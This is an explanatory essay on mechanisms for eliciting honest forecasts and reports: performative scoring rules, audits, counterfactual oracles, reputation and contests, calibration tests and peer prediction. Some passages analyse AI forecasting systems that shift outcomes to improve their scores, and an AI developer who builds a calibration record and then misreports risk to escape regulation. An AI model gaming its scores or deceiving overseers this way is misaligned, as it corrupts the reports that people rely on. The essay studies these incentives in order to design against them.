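A forecaster's expected penalty has two parts: the error in the forecast and the unpredictability of the event, which is largest when the chance is 50%. A weather forecaster can reduce only the error. The newspaper's system can also affect the event through its forecast, so it can accept an error of 5.4 points in exchange for a more predictable event. Even if it could publish only self-confirming forecasts, it would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, because the event is equally predictable at either chance. The bank's customers would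 prefer 10%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses a simpler model in which publishing a forecast moves the chance from its original value p a fraction α of the way towards the report r. The only self-confirming forecast is then p itself. When α is below one half, the report with the best expected Brier score is

r = p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α)

or 0% or 100% if the formula goes beyond those limits. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 70% chance of high inflation, and α is 0.2. The economist does best by publishing 76.7%, which raises the actual chance to 71.3%. If α is 0.4, the best report is 100%, and the actual chance rises to 82%.

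Chan proves that every strictly proper rule fails in this way unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. As with the regulator's smoothed threshold, a small enough exaggeration always gains the forecaster more than it loses. Whether the forecaster should exaggerate or understate their confidence to score best depends on how people react. If a confident forecast makes an election closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home, the forecaster does best by reporting less confidence than they have.

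Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report almost never matches the probabilities that result from it. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average difference was about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

For events with only two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes, but the rule is impractical because it weights accuracy very unevenly. Suppose each percentage point added to the report moves the actual chance by up to half a point, and the principal wants to keep the error below one point. The rule then makes accuracy about 65 times as important near 67% as near 50%, and any rule with such a guarantee must provably be similarly uneven. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In the bank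 example, even the two-outcome rule would favour either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast.

Developers can avoid this incentive by training a system to match the outcomes that its last forecast produced, without rewarding it for changing them. If the newspaper's system repeatedly revised its forecast in this way, it would settle at 10% if it started at 50%, and at 90% if it started at 70%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

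### Audits

Chan also considers a principal who can investigate a forecaster, for example by subpoenaing internal documents. In the model, the chance of catching a misreport rises with its size. If this chance is the square of the gap between r and p, and the fine equals the worst possible Brier score, the economist with α at 0.2 does best by publishing 72.5% instead of 76.7%. A fine ten times as large lowers the report to 70.4%, but no finite fine lowers it to exactly 70%.

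An audit works fully if the principal pays the forecaster a flat fee instead of paying by score. The forecaster then cannot gain from influencing the event, and honesty minimises the expected fine. But a flat fee gives the forecaster no reason to research the question, and the auditor must find out what the forecaster believed. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one, and that it is unclear how anyone would penalise an AI system for failing an audit.

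### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a design for AI systems that only answer questions, avoids the problem by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. The principal seals a random sample of forecasts, scores them once the outcomes are known, and reads and uses the rest. A sealed forecast cannot influence anyone, so under an ordinary proper scoring rule the system does best by reporting honestly.

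The drawback is that every forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. If the bank has a 20% chance of a run without any forecast, the system will report 20%, even though publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 16%. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, for example to show health officials how an epidemic would develop if they did nothing, but they don't predict what will happen once officials respond.

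The principal must also give up some forecasts that it needs. Sealing only one in a hundred keeps that loss small, but then only one forecast in a hundred can be scored. Sealing doesn't help when the reporter can affect the outcome directly, because the slow programmer can make a sealed forecast come true as easily as a published one. It also doesn't remove any stake the reporter has in the principal's decision.

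Epidemiologists have used a simpler method, which is to forecast only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 forecasting project that did this so that new health measures would have little effect on the figures. This limits the problem only for short-range forecasts, which leave little time to act.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Some events have no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing only if the forecast chance of a surge in infections is above 50%. Suppose a surge always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Then a forecast above 50% prevents the surge, while a forecast of 50% or lower lets it happen. The government can solve this by asking for two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none. The correct answers are 0% and 100%, and publishing them doesn't change either.

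Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home whatever the government decides, it can still change the number of infections.

Asking about each action also brings back the problem from decision markets. A forecaster can falsely predict a severe jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict, so that drivers take a more predictable road and the forecaster is scored only on that one. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, and they offer two ways around it.

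One scheme adds a small reward for accuracy to a payment based on the principal's own return. Oesterheld and Conitzer found that such a reward generally distorts the expert's recommendation. Boeken and colleagues show that it doesn't if the principal knows that the expected returns of any two actions differ by at least a certain amount and keeps the reward below what that difference would add to the expert's payment.

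The other removes unpredictability from the score. Suppose the principal observes n comparable outcomes after the same action, and the event happens in a fraction m of them. It charges the forecaster

(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average this equals the squared error in the forecast, (f − r)², so making the event more predictable no longer improves the score. In the bank example, all three self-confirming forecasts would have an expected penalty of zero, while announcing that a run is certain would have an expected penalty of 0.003. The forecaster would no longer gain by causing a run, but would still have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. The principal also needs at least two outcomes for each action, which it can get from daily traffic but not from a single bank.

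### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's scheme gives each of two experts their own score minus the other's. This removes the reward for making an event more predictable, because predictability improves both scores equally, and it works without repeated outcomes. Suppose two systems both forecast a bank run at 100%, and readers respond to the average of the two forecasts. Each system gets zero. If one of them says 95% instead, the actual chance becomes about 94%, and that system has the higher expected score because its forecast is closer to the actual chance. Hudson combines this competition with separate forecasts for each action, and proves that only zero-sum scoring gives the full result.

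Hudson shows that the principal could make honesty strictly best even for the options it rejects, by promising to take an option the experts disagree about whenever there is one. If both experts know the truth, they never disagree and the principal always gets its preferred option. But if one expert makes an honest mistake, the promise could force the principal to take a bad option.

Honest forecasts can still mislead if they group outcomes badly. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. It values the four possible results, from exceeding the target to major failure, at 10, 9, 5 and 0. The old system has chances of 5%, 65%, 25% and 5%, for an expected value of 7.6. The new one has chances of 45%, 30%, 5% and 20%, for an expected value of 7.45. Suppose the expert reports only the chances of "success" (the best two results) and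 "failure" (the other two), and the company assumes that the two results in each group are equally likely. The old system then appears to be worth 7.4 and the new one 7.75, so the company wrongly replaces its software.

The proposed remedy adds a second paid expert, who may further split the groups the first one chose. Both experts score higher for simpler groupings, but if the split changes the company's decision, the second expert gains and the first loses. The first expert therefore does best by giving the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision. The experimenters also used the method with language models, which chose small sets of software tests to help a weaker model judge code. As in Hudson's scheme, the guarantee assumes that both experts hold the same beliefs.

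## Reputation, contests and track records

Few principals pay forecasters by a scoring rule. A bank's economist or a brokerage's analyst draws a salary. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed that wanting to seem well informed gives forecasters a reason to shade their forecasts, even when they have no stake in anyone's decision. The usual argument for trusting them, that only accurate forecasters keep the good reputation that brings promotions and clients, therefore fails.

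### Seeming well informed

Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An economist's private research, the signal, points to 6%, and such signals also have a standard error of 2 points. Because the two are equally reliable, the economist's best estimate is 4%, halfway between them. In general, if μ is the public expectation and s is the signal, the honest forecast is

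ws + (1 − w)μ

where the weight w rises with the reliability of the signal and is one half here.

The audience doesn't know how good the economist's research is. When the growth figures come out, it infers the economist's signal from the forecast, and the closer that signal was to the truth, the better it thinks of the economist. An audience that expects honesty will read a forecast of 4% as a signal of 6%. But the economist expects growth of 4%, so a signal of 6% will probably turn out too high. The economist would look better with a signal of 4%, which an honest economist would turn into a forecast of 3%. The economist therefore forecasts 3%, which puts a weight of w² on the signal instead of w.

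If the audience learns to read a 3% forecast as a signal of 6%, the economist has to move the forecast even closer to 2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium lets the audience recover the whole signal. In one equilibrium, the economist says only whether growth will be above or below the public expectation, and the audience takes this to mean 3.1% or 0.9%. These forecasts are unbiased but crude. Their average squared error is 2.7, compared with 2 for honest forecasts and 4 for the public expectation alone, so the audience loses more than a third of the improvement that honest forecasts would give. In another, uninformative equilibrium, the economist says the same thing whatever the research shows, and the audience ignores it.

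Economists call statements that take no money or effort to make "cheap talk". Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in *Reputational cheap talk* that full honesty is impossible for almost any kind of continuous signal. With yes-or-no signals, honesty is possible only if the public is unsure enough about the event. For example, if experts' signals are right 70% of the time on average, honesty is an equilibrium only when the public chance of the event is between 30% and 70%. Suppose everyone thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. An expert whose instruments point to a dry day still thinks rain is 63% likely, and so predicts rain to have the best chance of being right. The principal therefore doesn't learn about the surprising instrument reading.

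Forecasters who know how good they are have a reason to exaggerate how far their views differ from the public expectation. Better-informed people hold views further from that expectation on average, so an extreme forecast can make a forecaster look talented.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the theory on 94 people in a laboratory. The reporter saw the colour of a ball's shell and had to forecast the colour of its core. The ball was equally likely to come from an urn in which shells always matched cores or from one in which the shell revealed nothing about the core. An evaluator then saw the report and the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, but those who saw an orange one could lie.

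Honesty could be an equilibrium when 60% of the cores were blue, but not when 80% were, because a reporter who saw an orange shell then still thought the core was 57% likely to be blue. Experienced reporters chose to be honest 49% of the time in the 60% case and 37% in the 80% case. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but about 30% of reporters mostly told the truth in both cases, and 41% mostly lied in both. Reporters learned to be honest in the 60% case when a computer played the evaluator and took every report at face value.

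Forecasters do best by being honest if their audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors, which amounts to using a scoring rule. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari similarly advises evaluators to tie their judgments to how accurate experts turn out to be. An employer can write such a rule into a contract, but the public can't commit to one and will draw whatever conclusions it likes from a forecast.

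### One prize for the best forecast

A contest commits to a rule in advance, but a single prize rewards exaggeration. Suppose 100 people forecast ten unrelated events, all believe that each event has a 70% chance, and the prize goes to whoever has the best total Brier score. If everyone is honest, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. A contestant who instead says 75% for every event wins outright if eight or more events happen, which has a 38% chance. Their expected score gets slightly worse, but they only care about the prize. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes how contestants generally accept a worse average score in return for a more variable one. If the other 99 all moved to 75%, the best reply would be to return to 70% and win if seven or fewer events happened, so contestants end up giving different forecasts.

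*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) found that forecasters who care about their rank as well as their score should typically push their reports towards 0% or 100%. Contests also lead people to exaggerate forecasts of quantities. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, a very large number of economists forecast growth and the closest one wins. Most forecasts cluster near the public expectation, so an economist who moves slightly away from it loses little chance of being right and faces fewer rivals. In the growth example, the weight on the signal rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and the economist with the 6% signal forecasts 4.5%. This exaggeration does less damage than the concern for reputation. A reader who knows the contest's rules can infer the signal from the 4.5% forecast, but one who takes the forecast at face value will be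 misled.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to predict college basketball results. Landgraf modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, can make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many results, whereas a forecaster can hold infinitely many beliefs, so some different reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, which then goes up or down according to how their score compares with the others':

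chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others)

The score can be any proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Comparing each score with the others' average makes the chances add up to 1. This comparison comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which used it for cash payments.

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly in an ordinary contest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever it happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. Under the lottery, an honest report gives the first forecaster a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't, or 50.5% on average. Reporting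 95% lowers the average to 49.4%. Honesty is best because the only part of the formula a contestant's report affects is their own proper score. As with other payments in lottery tickets, risk aversion should make no difference.

The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. In a contest with n contestants, nobody can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, and with 100 contestants, misreporting a probability by ten percentage points lowers a contestant's chance only from 1% to 0.99%. For contests with many unrelated questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but the number needed can be very large. If two forecasters have average Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.20, the better one has a 51% chance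 of winning each lottery and needs about 6,800 questions to have a 95% chance of the prize.

### What employers reward

Securities analysts forecast companies' earnings under their own names, so researchers can compare their forecasts with their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold forecasts (ones far from the consensus), even when those were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts therefore have good reason to stay close to the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts with more experience, a better record and a larger employer.

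Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* found a similar pattern among the economists in a *Business Week* survey, whose forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they became older and more established. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts this with data from a survey that keeps its forecasters anonymous. The difference is consistent with reputation causing Lamont's result, but the surveys may differ in other ways too.

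Across all forecasters, exaggeration seems to be more common than herding. The error in an honest forecast can't be predicted from the forecast itself, whereas exaggerated forecasts are too high when they are high and too low when they are low. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies find the second pattern, especially in analysts' earnings forecasts, though some economists doubt that it is statistically significant. The pattern fits the contest model but doesn't prove that forecasters are misreporting their beliefs. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, which they attribute to how people form beliefs rather than to strategy.

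The clearest evidence about rewards comes from Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), which used the earnings forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They counted a move to one of the ten or so most prestigious houses as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were most often above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

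These percentages make the effects look larger than they are, because only 2% or 3% of analysts at less prestigious houses moved to a more prestigious one in any year. Being among the most optimistic tenth added about 2.5 percentage points to an analyst's chance of moving up. Hong and Kubik also could not observe pay, and optimists may have had other qualities that employers liked. But optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when the analyst's employer had sold the covered company's shares to the public and so profited from enthusiasm about them. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996–2000.

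Investors want accurate forecasts from analysts, but the brokerages that decide analysts' promotions also earn fees from the companies the analysts cover and commissions from trading. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) tried to distinguish exaggeration meant to sell shares from sincere optimism. Analysts issue earnings forecasts and buy or sell recommendations at the same time, and small investors follow the recommendations but not the forecasts. A sincere optimist would be too positive in both, while an analyst who wanted to sell shares to small investors would exaggerate only in the recommendations. A principal who relies on a forecaster's reputation should therefore ask who can promote or dismiss the forecaster, and what that person wants to hear.

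### What a good record proves

A principal might instead ignore opinion and check the forecasts against the outcomes. The obvious test is calibration, which compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather does.

A simple version of the method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster keeps a record of how often it rained on the days given each forecast. If one record is exactly right, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because it can't have rained on fewer than 0% of the days given 0%, or on more than 100% of the days given 100%. Suppose it has rained 3 days too many on the days given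 60%, and 1 day too few on the days given 70%. The forecaster picks between the two at random, with each forecast's probability proportional to the size of the other's error, so 60% has a one-quarter chance and 70% has three quarters. Rain would worsen the 60% record if 60% was picked and improve the 70% record if 70% was picked, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether it rains or not. Over time, every forecast used often enough comes close to being calibrated, and a finer grid brings it closer. The method needs only that nobody who controls the outcome sees the random choice first.

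Sandroni extended this in 2003 to every test that uses only forecasts and outcomes, ends after a fixed number of rounds, and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The argument treats the test as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If the opponent had to reveal its method first, including the probabilities behind any random choices, the forecaster could report those probabilities and would nearly always pass. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of commitment doesn't matter in this game, so the forecaster can randomise in a way that nearly always passes, whatever the weather. If a test passes a true expert 95% of the time, someone who knows only how the test works can therefore also pass it 95% of the time.

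Finding that strategy may take an impractical amount of computation, and few impostors would try, because repeating the long-term average also passes a calibration test. But the theorems show that no test of a single forecaster's record, however sophisticated, would prove that the forecaster is knowledgeable.

Comparing forecasters can expose an uninformed one who would pass a calibration test alone. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest. One forecaster knows which days are which, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. Feinberg and Stewart proposed in 2008 to group the days by the rival's forecast and check each forecaster's calibration within each group. On the days when the first forecaster says 90%, the second says 50%, but it rains 90% of the time, so the second fails. A true expert passes this test whatever the rivals do, and an impostor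 tested alongside one fails for all but a small class of weather processes.

The second forecaster also does worse under a proper score, with an average Brier score of 0.25 compared with the expert's 0.09. The two must be compared on the same questions, though, since anyone can score well on rare events by giving them a low chance. Comparison also requires a rival who knows about as much, and the contractor may be the only one who has surveyed the site. If the principal gives all its business to the forecaster with the best score, it creates another contest with a single prize.

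### How many forecasts it takes

Even the plainest check, for forecasts that are simply too low, needs more outcomes than most reporters produce. Suppose the events that a contractor gives a 20% chance really happen 30% of the time. The city wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a contractor whose 20% is right, and an 80% chance of catching one whose events happen 30% of the time. The standard formula, which uses the normal approximation, gives the number of independent forecasts it needs:

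n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.3 − 0.2)]² ≈ 109

On the standard normal curve, 5% of the area lies above 1.645 and 80% lies below 0.842. Out of 109 such events, about 22 should happen if the forecasts are right and about 33 if they are too low. The city would object if 29 or more happened. The table shows how many events are needed for other gaps.

| Stated chance | Actual frequency | Independent forecasts needed |
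|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 29 |
| 20% | 30% | 109 |
| 24% | 30% | 329 |
| 1% | 2% | 793 |

The third row shows the AI developer who believes the probability is 30% but reports 24% to escape regulation. Extreme lies about rare events are easier to expose, because a single failure is enough to discredit a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight. But if the true risk is 1 in 100 per flight, an 80% chance of seeing that failure requires about 160 flights.

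Comparing a forecaster with a rival doesn't much reduce the number of questions needed to judge their accuracy. If one forecaster says 20% on every question, another says 30%, and the true probability is 30%, it still takes about 230 independent questions before the second has a 95% chance of the better Brier score.

With ten forecasts of 20%, the city could object only if five or more of the events happened, and it would catch the contractor 15% of the time. At four forecasts a year, it would need 27 years to collect 109. Someone who forecasts ten years ahead will have no record for the first ten years, and the people who made the forecasts may have moved on by then.

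Correlated forecasts are worse still. If one steel shortage can delay every bridge in the city, 50 late bridges may be little more evidence than one. When each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, n forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand forecasts are worth fewer than 20, and no number is ever worth more than that. If the outcomes fall into separate groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group, the city needs about 400 forecasts instead of 109. Witkowski and colleagues prove a related limit for contests: if all the events are copies of one another, no mechanism can reliably find the best forecaster, however many events there are.

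A forecaster who shades a probability can easily deny having done so. An experimental study of financial markets, co-written by the economist Villeval, found that when people could build a reputation, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones.

Principals can collect evidence faster by asking for many short-term forecasts, such as monthly construction milestones or the results of individual safety tests. They can also pool forecasts that state different probabilities, by comparing the sum of those probabilities with the number of events that happened. Twenty forecasts a quarter would produce 109 in under a year and a half. But reporters usually have little reason to distort these forecasts. A developer could report honestly on a hundred small questions, earn a deserved reputation for calibration, and then use it to get a false report of 24% believed on the one question where 10 million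 dollars depends on the answer.

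## Peer prediction: scoring reports against other reports

Some questions never produce an outcome that a principal can use. Nobody can measure how noisy a hotel room was last night, or count the deaths that a rejected policy would have prevented. Other outcomes, such as the temperature at the end of the century, come too late to affect anyone's pay. But if several people know something about the question, the principal can score each person's report against the other reports. Economists and computer scientists call this peer prediction. They developed it mainly for product reviews and student grading, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models.

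### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose an inn has two rooms, and each morning a booking site asks both guests how quiet their rooms were. A guest's signal is high after a quiet night and low after a noisy one. The noise usually comes from a bar on one side or a road on the other, so it rarely disturbs both rooms. The table shows how often each combination of signals occurs.

| | Second guest: high | Second guest: low |
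|---|---|---|
| First guest: high | 50% | 24% |
| First guest: low | 24% | 2% |

The obvious scheme pays each guest a dollar if their reports match. The first guest has a noisy night 26% of the time, and 24% of the time the first has a noisy night while the second sleeps well. A guest who slept badly therefore expects the other to say "high" with probability 92% (24/26). An honest complaint earns 8 cents on average, while a false "high" earns 92 cents. Guests who slept well also do best by saying "high", so neither guest reports the noise.

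Rewarding people for agreeing with other reports can encourage misreporting even when one person's bad experience makes another's more likely. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for matching the next buyer's report encourages them to hide the complaint.

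### Scoring the forecast behind the report

Miller and colleagues propose that the principal turn each report into the forecast it implies about the other person's report, and then score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. At the inn, the guests only say what they heard, and the site calculates the forecasts. A guest who slept well should expect the other guest to say "high" with probability 0.50/0.74, or about 68%, so the site treats "high" as a 68% forecast that the other guest will say "high". A guest who slept badly should expect the other to say "high" with probability 12/13, or about 92%, so the site treats "low" as a 92% forecast of "high".

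With the log score, a guest who slept well and says so expects

(25/37) ln(25/37) + (12/37) ln(12/37) = −0.63

If the same guest says "low", the site scores the wrong forecast, and the guest expects

(25/37) ln(12/13) + (12/37) ln(1/13) = −0.89

A guest who slept badly expects −0.27 from answering honestly and −0.45 from saying "high". The site can add a constant to make all the payments positive, and can scale them up if guests need an incentive to answer carefully. Neither change affects which report is best.

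These calculations assume that the other guest is honest. Honest reporting by both guests is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by being the only one to lie.

### What the method assumes

Miller and colleagues use an example closer to ordinary reviewing. Put in terms of restaurants, half of all restaurants are good and half are poor, and a diner has an 85% chance of enjoying a meal at a good one and a 45% chance at a poor one. A diner who enjoyed the meal thinks the next diner there has a 71% chance of enjoying theirs, and one who didn't thinks the chance is 54%.

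The method works only if these two figures differ. If a diner's bad meal were no evidence about the next diner's meal, both reports would imply the same forecast and earn the same score. Miller and colleagues show that when products differ in the experiences they produce, different signals lead to identical forecasts only by coincidence. But if the two figures are close, lying lowers a diner's expected score very little.

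The principal must also know the diners' common prior. Suppose a diner has a bad meal but has heard that the restaurant is excellent, and so gives the next diner a 70% chance of enjoying it. The principal would treat "low" as a forecast of 54% and "high" as a forecast of 71%. A diner who has had a bad meal does better by saying "high" whenever they put the next diner's chance of a good meal above about 63%, so this diner gains by misreporting. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings and letting raters state any beliefs that differ from it before they try the product.

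A rater may also know something about the person whose report will determine the rater's score. An economist on a mixed review panel might dislike a proposal but know that the computer scientists will love it. If the panel asks only for an overall opinion, the economist has a reason to shift their report toward what the computer scientists will think. Miller and colleagues would ask for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view.

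*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two ways to score reports without knowing the prior. One is to ask reporters what they expect others to say, as in the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The other is to compare reports on many similar questions.

Finally, the method assumes that raters have no stake in the result. Miller and colleagues suggest overcoming a conflict of interest by raising the payments. A diner who had a bad meal expects to lose about 0.07 of a point of log score by saying "high". If the diner is a friend of the owner and values a good review at 10 dollars, each point must be worth about 145 dollars to make honesty pay. The payment for saying "high" would then vary by 131 dollars, depending on what one other diner said. The larger payments would still work only if that other diner was honest.

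### Ignoring the food together

Suppose both diners say "high" whatever they eat. Each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, compared with an average of −0.63 if both are honest. Neither gains by changing alone, because saying "low" would score ln 0.54, or −0.62, against a diner who always says "high". This uninformative equilibrium gives both diners higher scores than the truthful one, and neither has to think about the food.

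No scheme that uses only reports can rule out uninformative equilibria. If everyone else ignores their signals, a reporter's own signal doesn't help predict what the others will report. Miller and colleagues point out that if the raters fund each other's payments, they can't all make money by colluding. But honest raters then also receive nothing on average, so colluding still saves them effort.

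A principal can at least try to make honesty the equilibrium that pays the most. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show how to do this when there are two possible signals and the principal knows the prior. They choose the scoring rule to suit the prior, and slightly modify the method so that reporters who agree on one answer in advance earn less than they would by being honest.

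*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested what people do when there are several equilibria. Online workers played children who had each received a candy, either M&M's or gummy bears, from the same house. They didn't know which of two kinds of house it was, but receiving one candy made it more likely that the others had received the same. Each child reported a candy to a clown, who paid them based on their own report and the others'. The workers could not talk to each other, but they played 20 or 30 rounds in the same group of three or four and saw a summary of the others' reports after each round.

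In the first version, a worker could expect 91 cents per round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone always said M&M's. The share of groups in which everyone always said M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. When always saying M&M's and always saying gummy bears paid the same, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

Gao and colleagues then tried two payment rules for groups of four that were meant to discourage this. Under the first, always giving the same answer was no longer an equilibrium for a group. Under the second, each member of such a group earned 15 cents a round, compared with an expected 50 cents for honesty. Almost no groups settled on a single answer under either rule, but none became consistently honest. In a final version, workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds told the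 truth throughout.

The flat payment worked well partly because honesty took no effort. The workers only had to repeat what was on their screens, whereas a reviewer has to read the essay first, and flat pay gives no reason to do so. The workers also played with the same group for many rounds, which made coordination easier than it would be among strangers. Kong and colleagues object that the workers saw only the payoffs and that a real surveyor would encourage them to be honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites another study in which uninformative reports did not seem to be a problem, though that study offered many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on one. Still, the fourth version of the candy experiment shows that people may fail to find the truthful equilibrium even when it pays over three times as much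 as always agreeing.

### Comparing reports on many questions

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed comparing how often two people agree about the same thing with how often they agree about different things. Suppose two diners review the same restaurant, and each also reviews one that the other hasn't visited. Each earns a dollar if they agree about the shared restaurant and loses a dollar if their reports on the other two match. The diners mustn't know in advance which restaurant they share.

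With the restaurant figures above, honest diners agree about the same restaurant 62.5% of the time and about different ones 54.5% of the time, so each earns 8 cents on average. Diners who always say "high" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. The principal doesn't need to know the prior, but *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the method requires yes-or-no signals that are positively correlated. At the inn, where one guest's bad night makes the other's less likely, honest guests would lose 9.5 cents on average.

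The Dasgupta and Ghosh payment can also reward misreporting when a question has more than two possible answers. If a grader who thinks an essay deserves one star out of five believes that another grader is unusually likely to give it one or two, both can gain by reporting one star for every essay they think deserves two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments by students in 17 online courses. Extending the payment to these grades would have made honesty the best strategy for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five.

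Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, pays for any pair of reports that is more common on the same task than on different ones. One star and two stars would count as a match in the example, as would "high" and "low" at the inn, so honest guests would earn 9.5 cents instead of losing 9.5 cents. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and ignoring one's signal always pays less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the principal must know which pairs of signals are positively correlated, but not how strongly. With enough tasks, the principal can use the reports to estimate which pairs these are.

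Kong proposed another version in 2020, which *Evidence Markets* (2026) lists among the methods that work under weaker assumptions. For two possible answers, the principal divides the shared tasks into two batches and counts in each batch how often the pair reported high-high, high-low, low-high and low-low. The score for a batch is

(high-high × low-low) − (high-low × low-high)

which is the determinant of the table of counts, and the payment is the product of the two scores. On average this is proportional to the square of the determinant of the true table of probabilities. If a reporter distorts their signals in the same way on every task, that square is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so no distortion can raise the expected payment, whatever the other person does. The method works equally well for the inn and the restaurants without the principal knowing which signals go together.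 Its weakness is that the payment is mostly noise. With four shared restaurants, two honest diners would earn an average of only 0.64 cents for each dollar by which the principal multiplies the score.

The newest methods extend this approach to rankings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proposes paying reporters according to how many pairs of items they rank in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. For a broad class of models, if the peer is honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as a dishonest one to earn more than any given amount. Honesty is therefore best for risk-averse reporters too, which most scoring rules can't achieve.

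All these methods need several interchangeable tasks on which people behave the same way. Restaurant reviews nearly meet this requirement, but a forecast of whether a particular AI model will cross a risk threshold doesn't.

### Shortcuts and spot checks

The theory so far assumes that reporters have only the signal the principal wants in common. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people can also coordinate on something irrelevant. Students grading essays could coordinate on length, which they can see without reading. Two diners could say "high" for any restaurant whose name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet and "low" for the rest. If half the restaurants get "high", the diners agree every time about the same restaurant and half the time about different ones. The Dasgupta and Ghosh payment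 then gives them 50 cents each, compared with 8 cents for honest reviews, even if they never eat at the restaurants. Kong's method would also pay them far more than honest diners.

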